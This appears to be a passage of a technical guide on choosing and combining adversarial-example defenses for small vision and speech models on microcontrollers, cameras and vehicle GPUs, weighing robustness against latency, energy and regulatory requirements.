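Averaging on the device makes its answers more consistent but slows it down. Ten resized copies take as long as about 12 ordinary forward passes, or 0.44 seconds on the fastest board and 3 seconds on the slowest. Qin and colleagues point out that a majority vote also gives query attackers more accurate feedback. To slow these attackers down, one random draw per picture works better and takes less computation.

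### Switching precision at random

With random precision switching, the device picks a random bit width for each input, such as 4, 6 or 8 bits, and runs the network at that precision. The method doesn't alter the image, so the input keeps its shape, and it takes one forward pass and very few random bits. It can also save time and energy on hardware that runs faster at low precision.

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) starts from adversarially trained models and rounds them to different precisions after training. Attacks made at one precision transferred poorly to the others, so the method switches precision at random during both training and inference. The quantized networks reportedly became much more robust than their full-precision counterparts and did better than the leading adversarial training methods of the time. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) describes a chip designed for this switching, aiming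 for efficiency as well as robustness.

An attacker can target all the precisions at once, even if attacks transfer poorly from one to another. A device has only a handful of precisions, so the attacker can average the gradients over all of them at every step, without sampling error. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated a vote among networks at three precisions by attacking the networks' average. Coarse rounding also masks gradients, which may account for some of the reported gain in robustness.

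The evidence on transfer is also mixed. The C&W-L∞ images that Costa and Pinto made in floating point fooled their int-8 CIFAR-10 model 94% of the time, although that model had no adversarial training. A developer who wants to use switching should attack each precision separately with straight-through gradients, then attack the average, and test every resulting image at every precision.

An ordinary int8 microcontroller gains no speed from switching to a lower precision. It can imitate one by dropping the lowest bits of each weight, but the multiplications take just as long. Each precision also needs its own scales and clean-accuracy test, since users will get the least precise version's answers whenever the device randomly selects it.

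## Choosing and combining defenses within a device's budget

A developer can rule out most defenses by counting forward passes. The table lists the forward passes and accuracy losses from the earlier sections. The accuracy losses come from different models and datasets, so they are only a rough guide.

| Defense | Training | Passes per input | Extra memory | Clean accuracy lost | Assurance | Attackers covered |
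|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8–11 times ordinary | 1 | None | 1–12 points (int-8 models) | Test results only | White-box, within the trained budget |
| Training on interval bounds | Hours to days, plus verification | 1 | None | Roughly 15 points at 2/255, 40 at 8/255 | Proof | Any L∞ change within ε |
| Randomized smoothing | About ordinary | 100 or more to predict, up to 100,000 to certify | Little | About 9 points (ImageNet, σ = 0.25) | Proof with a small chance of error | Any L2 change within the radius |
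| Patch masking, 3 × 3 masks | Fine-tuning on masked images | 9–45 | None | Depends on mask size | Proof | One patch up to a set size |
| Squeezing as a filter | None | 1 | One image copy | 4–6 points (median filter) | Test results only | Those unaware of the filter |
| Squeezing as a detector | None | 2–4 | One image copy | About 5% false alarms | Test results only | Mostly those unaware of the detector |
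| Random resizing and padding | None | 1.23 | Up to 23% more working memory | 1–3 points | None | Those unaware of the randomness |
| Small input noise | None | 1 | Little | 1–3 points | Test results only | Some query attackers |

Only the defenses in the first two rows protect against white-box attackers in a single pass, and the second loses too much accuracy for most color cameras. Adversarial training is therefore the usual starting point, and another defense is worth adding only if its benefit justifies the extra overhead.

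### Energy

Published figures for the energy these defenses use are scarce. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) points out that MLPerf Tiny measures latency and energy but has no track for adversarial robustness, and that RobustBench does not account for the energy a defense uses.

The number of passes is a fair substitute for energy use if each pass runs the same way. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) measured an exception on a programmable chip (FPGA). The defense lowers the supply voltage until the chip makes occasional errors, which disturb an attack much as random noise would. A single pass at low voltage used about 30% less energy than a normal one, and a detector with two passes used about 1.7 times the normal energy rather than twice. Saving energy doesn't make the defense secure,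 because an attacker can average over random hardware errors just as they can over random resizing.

Certification by smoothing would drain a battery quickly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues measured 91.8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, which would use about 640 to 2,300 joules at the Jetson Orin Nano's rated 7 to 25 watts. A 10 watt-hour battery would be empty after 16 to 56 images.

### A battery microcontroller answering once a second

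A battery-powered doorbell might need to check once a second whether a person is at the door. One pass takes 36 ms on Huckelberry and colleagues' fastest board, so 27 passes fit into a second. On their slowest board, a pass takes 245 ms, so only four fit.

The battery sets a tighter limit. Assume that it holds 10 watt-hours, that the chip draws 0.3 watts while computing, and that the camera and the sleeping chip together draw 2 milliwatts. With t seconds of computing per answer, the average power in watts is

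P = 0.002 + 0.3 · t

| Defense | Computing time per answer | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, or none | 36 ms | 33 days |
| Median filter | 38 ms | 31 days |
| Random resizing and padding | 44 ms | 27 days |
| Squeezing detector, one squeezer | 74 ms | 17 days |
| Patch masking, if all nine answers agree | 324 ms | 4 days |
| Smoothing with 100 copies | 3,600 ms | Does not fit |

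The best choice here is an adversarially trained int8 model with no other defense. The median filter would fit the device's budget, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does little against an attacker who knows about it.

The main difficulty is the loss of accuracy. Hardening lowered the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's person detector on clean images by more than 12 points, even with a small training budget. If the product can't tolerate such a loss, the developer has to accept a weaker defense or pay for a chip that can hold a larger network.

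If a motion sensor wakes the camera for 2% of the day, the battery lasts more than three months with nine-pass patch masking, longer than with an undefended model that runs continuously. The software should still stop at 27 passes, because an attacker can force up to 45.

The largest remaining risk without masking is a well-designed sticker. With masking, the largest risks are two stickers used together and a visitor so far away that one mask hides them. Either way, someone who extracts the model can probably still fool it by feeding in changes of 8/255 through the sensor connection.

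### A camera with an NPU at 30 frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames a second has 33 ms to process each frame. Suppose it detects whether anyone is in a restricted area, using a network that takes a billion operations per pass. The NPU in the STM32N6 peaks at 600 billion operations a second. If it reaches a third of that in practice, one pass takes 5 ms. Allowing 8 ms for capturing the image and other work leaves time for five passes.

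Filters can take longer than the network here because they may have to run on the CPU. On a 256 by 256 color image, a 2 by 2 median filter needs about 1.4 million comparisons. At 100 million comparisons a second, the filter would take 14 ms, nearly as long as three passes on the NPU. Vector instructions could shorten this a lot, so the developer should time the filter before ruling it out.

Nine masks take 45 ms, too long for one frame, but the camera can spread them over several. Each frame has room for four masked passes after the normal one, so a check takes three frames and the camera can complete ten a second. If the answers differ, a second round may bring the total to 45 passes, which would take 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds. The camera has to store the frame it is checking, which takes about 200 KB of the chip's 4.2 MB.

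Energy is a minor concern. At the chip's average of 3 trillion operations per second per watt, a pass uses about a third of a millijoule. Thirty normal passes a second draw 10 milliwatts, and the mask checks add another 30 milliwatts.

The sensible choice is an adversarially trained int8 network with mask checks ten times a second. Fine-tuning on images with blanked-out squares prepares the network for masking, but those images also need adversarial noise, or the fine-tuning will undo much of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

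The mask check's proof covers only one patch of limited size, so it doesn't hold if an attacker also adds faint noise to the rest of the image. A patch can also trigger the second round repeatedly, and each time the camera relies on its unmasked answer for 0.4 seconds. The product needs a rule for that interval, such as reporting a person until the check finishes.

### An embedded GPU in a vehicle

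A car at 50 km/h moves about half a meter in the 33 ms between frames. Certifying even a tiny image with 100,000 noisy copies took 92 seconds on the Orin Nano, during which the car would travel 1.3 km, so this certification is far too slow to run between frames.

Vehicles also face attacks on their response time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveys attacks that try to raise a model's energy use or delay. Object detectors are vulnerable because they propose many overlapping boxes and then remove the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. An image that triggers thousands of false boxes makes this step much slower. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), two such attacks pushed detectors past the 33 ms limit even on an A100, a server GPU. After training against these attacks, three generations of YOLO detectors took 13, 17 and 23 ms on a Jetson Orin NX, close to their normal times.

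Only the fastest of the three leaves time for a second full pass. On the older Jetson TX2, none of Canady and colleagues' hardened detectors would have run even once per frame within the limit.

The remaining time is better used on small regions that matter. Suppose the 13 ms detector finds a road sign and a second network classifies a 32 by 32 pixel crop of it. In a test by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, a SqueezeNet on the Orin Nano took 33.3 seconds to process 100,000 noisy copies, or 0.33 ms each. At that speed, nine masked copies take 3 ms and the full 45 take 15 ms, which fits into the 20 ms left. Small batches may run less efficiently, so this needs timing on the vehicle's own module. To cover a 5 by 5 pixel sticker, each mask has to be 14 pixels wide, which hides 19% of the crop.

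Randomized smoothing would also fit the budget on the crop, but it can't certify against a change as large as the sticker's. With 10 noisy copies to guess the class and 30 to estimate how often the model predicts it, the largest certified L2 radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.2, while the 5 by 5 pixel sticker can make an L2 change of 8.7.

The best choice for the vehicle is a detector trained against attacks that cause wrong answers or slow it down, followed by masked classification of the signs. The software should also limit the number of boxes and passes so that no image can delay the next decision. A serious risk remains because nothing certifies the detector. If an attacker makes it miss a sign or a pedestrian, there is no crop to check, so the vehicle needs other evidence, such as radar, map data and earlier frames.

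### When two defenses add up

Suppose a filter and a detector each stop half of all attacks. If their failures were unrelated, a quarter of the attacks would succeed. But an attacker who knows about both looks for changes that pass both, and He and colleagues showed with three combined detectors that such changes may be easy to find.

Xie and colleagues combined input randomization, which worked well against multi-step attacks, with adversarial training, which worked well against single-step attacks, so each seemed to cover the other's weakness. Their high score in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) supported the idea, but the attackers there could not adapt to their entry. PGD with a new random size and position at each step is a multi-step attack that also accounts for the randomness, so the combination has no obvious defense against it. Xie and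 colleagues also used a weak form of adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training, which left Costa and Pinto's three int-8 models with 0.5% to 7% accuracy under C&W-L∞.

Feature squeezing by reducing color depth can undermine an adversarially trained model, because rounding to 3 bits can make an attacker's changes more than four times as large as those the model trained on. A developer who wants both defenses has to include the rounding when generating adversarial training examples.

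A median filter is safer because it never enlarges an L∞ change. If no value in a window moves by more than 8 levels, the median can't either. The filter still blurs the image, so the network should train on filtered images to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

Adaptive attacks defeated a combination of input randomization and feature squeezing in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, and a simple calculation suggests one reason. With 3-bit color, a value of 130 is at position 3.57 on the scale of levels and always rounds to 4. Adding random noise as wide as one step before rounding makes the value round to 4 in 57% of draws and to 3 in the rest, for an average of 3.57. Raising the input by 8 then raises the average output by 8. Averaging over many draws therefore cancels the effect of rounding and gives an attacker a usable gradient.

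Combining robust training with noise or smoothing has the best evidence. In Qin and colleagues' tests, adding noise to an adversarially trained network nearly halved the success rate of Square Attack but barely helped against NES. Neither attack used the model's weights, so these results don't apply to an attacker who has extracted the model.

A weak test can't hide a flaw in certified smoothing, because the proof covers the whole system whatever the base classifier is. A better base classifier lets smoothing certify more inputs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report that smoothing an ensemble of networks at σ = 0.5 certified 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41.4% for one network. They also cite work that smooths adversarially trained networks.

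If a combination of defenses has no proof of robustness, the developer should compare the complete system with the hardened model alone, using the strongest adaptive attack on each. Suppose the hardened model has 45% robust accuracy, and adding a filter raises it to 60% under ordinary PGD. If an attack that computes gradients through the filter lowers accuracy to 44%, the filter has only made ordinary PGD less effective, without making the system more robust. The developer should then remove the filter, since it also adds latency and lowers clean accuracy.

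### Screening on the device and checking on a server

A small device can run a lightweight detector and leave heavier computation to a server. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector with three layers and about 12 KB of weights. Each layer computes the average size of its outputs, and training pushes this number down for clean images and up for attacked ones. If the first layer's number is clearly low or clearly high, the detector stops there, an early exit that saves computation on easy images. Otherwise the image goes on to the next layer.

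Only images that pass reach the classifier on the server. The table gives the share of attacked images that got through and fooled it.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, no detector | CIFAR-100, detector | Tiny-ImageNet, no detector | Tiny-ImageNet, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 96% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| C&W | 89% | 6% | 94% | 10% |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 69% | 13% | 77% | 18% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images fell from 62% to 59%, so the detector blocked about one in twenty of the images the server would have classified correctly.

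These are good results for such a small network, but the attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its output to the loss, keeping that output low while changing the classifier's answer. The detector also flagged images with random noise as attacks, which Moitra and colleagues counted as a success. Cameras produce noisy images at night, so a product might reject many harmless ones. The 8-bit version detected attacks less well than the 12-bit and 16-bit versions, which is a problem for accelerators that support only 8-bit integers.

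The energy savings depend on how common attacks are. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the detector took 0.3 ms if it stopped after one layer and 1.3 ms for all three, while sending a CIFAR-100 image over Wi-Fi took 3.5 ms. At the reported current and voltage, screening uses 0.4 to 1.9 millijoules and sending uses 6.7. The reported 12 volts are odd for a board that normally runs on 5, but the ratio between the two figures doesn't depend on the voltage. Screening saves energy only by preventing transmissions, so at least 6% to 28% of the images would have to be attacks, depending on how many layers run. Moitra and colleagues' energy comparisons assumed 50%. In ordinary use, almost no images are attacks, so the detector increases energy use.

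*EdgeShield* (2024) measures the time and energy used by a similar early check. On a desktop GPU, detection after the first layer of MobileNet-V2 took 1.05 ms and 130 millijoules, compared with 2.59 ms and 358 millijoules for the full network. If the two run separately, the check adds about 40% to the processing time for every clean image. Reusing the first layer's output would reduce this overhead.

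An attacker can also exploit early exits by crafting an image whose scores stay in the uncertain range, so that it passes through every layer. The time budget therefore has to allow for running every layer on every image.

A device that classifies images itself could send only suspicious ones to the server. Canady and colleagues propose something similar, using a larger model elsewhere to check the small one. The doorbell in the earlier example would send its 4,320 false alarms a day. If the server checked each with the fast early-stopping version of smoothing, at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, it would need 1.4 GPU-hours per doorbell per day. A million doorbells would need 60,000 GPUs, so one pass through a large hardened network is a much more realistic check.

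The server can check only the images the device sends, so an image that fools both the screening step and the local model never reaches the server's more compute-intensive check. The device also needs a fallback for when the connection fails, since an attacker may be able to jam it. Sending images gives up some of the privacy that was a reason to run the model locally.

### Speech, sensors and text

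Keyword spotting, the recognition of a few spoken commands, is the best-documented case outside images. *VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) hardened two networks small enough for a microcontroller. TC-ResNet has 67,700 weights and needs 1.6 million multiplications per one-second clip, while XVector has 80,400 weights and needs 2.9 million. The table gives results for 12 classes under AutoAttack with ε = 0.0015.

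| Training | TC-ResNet, clean | TC-ResNet, attacked | XVector, clean | XVector, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 2.7% | 96.4% | 3.1% |
| TRADES | 93.7% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher | 95.7% | 5.1% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| VIC-KD from the same teacher | 95.4% | 83.7% | 96.4% | 86.3% |

TRADES lowered the clean accuracy of these tiny networks by less than two points, far less than adversarial training did for most of the small image models. The task may be easier, and the perturbation budget is numerically about a twentieth of 8/255, though the scales of sound and images aren't directly comparable.

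VIC-KD combines TRADES with a large speech model as the teacher. It trains the student to represent an attacked clip internally much as the teacher represents the clean one. The two networks receive differently altered versions of the same recording. This recovered the lost clean accuracy and added 4 to 6 points of robust accuracy. Training took four times as long as with an earlier robust distillation method, but the method adds no overhead on the device.

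The third row shows that a student doesn't inherit robustness from a robust teacher unless its own training includes attacks. VIC-KD worked about as well with an ordinary teacher, so Guimarães and colleagues advise against hardening a teacher just for distillation. All of the attacks were digital. An adversarial sound played in a room would have to work despite echoes and background noise, and an int-8 version of the model would need its own test.

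For other sensors, the developer has to derive the perturbation budget from how an attacker can physically affect the sensor. An attacker may be able to shake an accelerometer but not change each reading independently. Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal models lost more than half their accuracy to PGD, so small non-image models aren't safe by default.

These methods don't transfer directly to language models on phones. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a limit of 8/255 per value doesn't apply, and an attacker who can insert a whole paragraph isn't limited to small changes. A threat model for text has to specify which parts of the input the attacker controls. A defense that repeats inference may also have to generate a full answer each time.

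### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. A camera that identifies people remotely by their faces is generally high-risk, while a doorbell that only detects people probably is not.

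The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, and its main obligations apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers have to base the design on a risk assessment, test security regularly and fix vulnerabilities through updates, normally for at least five years. A developer may therefore have to replace a model after release, and should choose defenses that leave memory for a larger one.

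Cars come under a separate rule, UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to assess cyber risks and test their countermeasures before type approval. None of these texts prescribes a particular defense, so the developer has to justify the choice with a threat model and test results.

### Accepting a hardened model

Costa and Pinto count a defense as successful if accuracy under attack is less than 20 points below the undefended model's clean accuracy. This threshold is convenient for comparing defenses but too loose for a product. It allows their person detector an accuracy of 71% under attack, when random guessing between two classes gives about 50%.

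A developer should set the limits before testing and accept the model only if all of these hold:

- **Clean accuracy** is above the product's minimum, with separate limits for missed people and false alarms.
- **Robust accuracy** is above its minimum by more than the sampling error, under every attack in the protocol. With 1,000 images, a claim of 60% needs a measured value of at least 63%.
- **Each added defense** improves the complete system under an adaptive attack. Otherwise the developer removes it.
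- **Certificates** come from the integer file that will ship, or from calculations that copy its arithmetic exactly.
- **Time, memory and energy** stay within budget on the worst inputs the tester can construct, including images that trigger every check or many false boxes.
- **The fallback** for alarms, abstentions and timeouts works on the device and doesn't give the attacker what they want.

An update can invalidate these results even if the weights stay the same. A new conversion tool may set different scales, a new driver may round differently, and a new camera module changes the images. After any such change, the developer should first replay the saved clean and attacked images and compare the model's raw integer outputs with the old version's. If all the outputs match and the processing before and after the model is unchanged, the old results very likely still apply, and the developer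 only needs to remeasure time and energy.

If the outputs differ, the developer has to attack the new model afresh and repeat any certification. The developer always has to do both after changing the weights, bit width or detection threshold.

The developer should also repeat the test when someone publishes a stronger attack, even if the product hasn't changed. The developer should therefore keep the float model, the simulated int-8 version and the training code for as long as it supports the product. Without them, a tester would have to attack the shipped file as an outsider would, and would probably overestimate its robustness.
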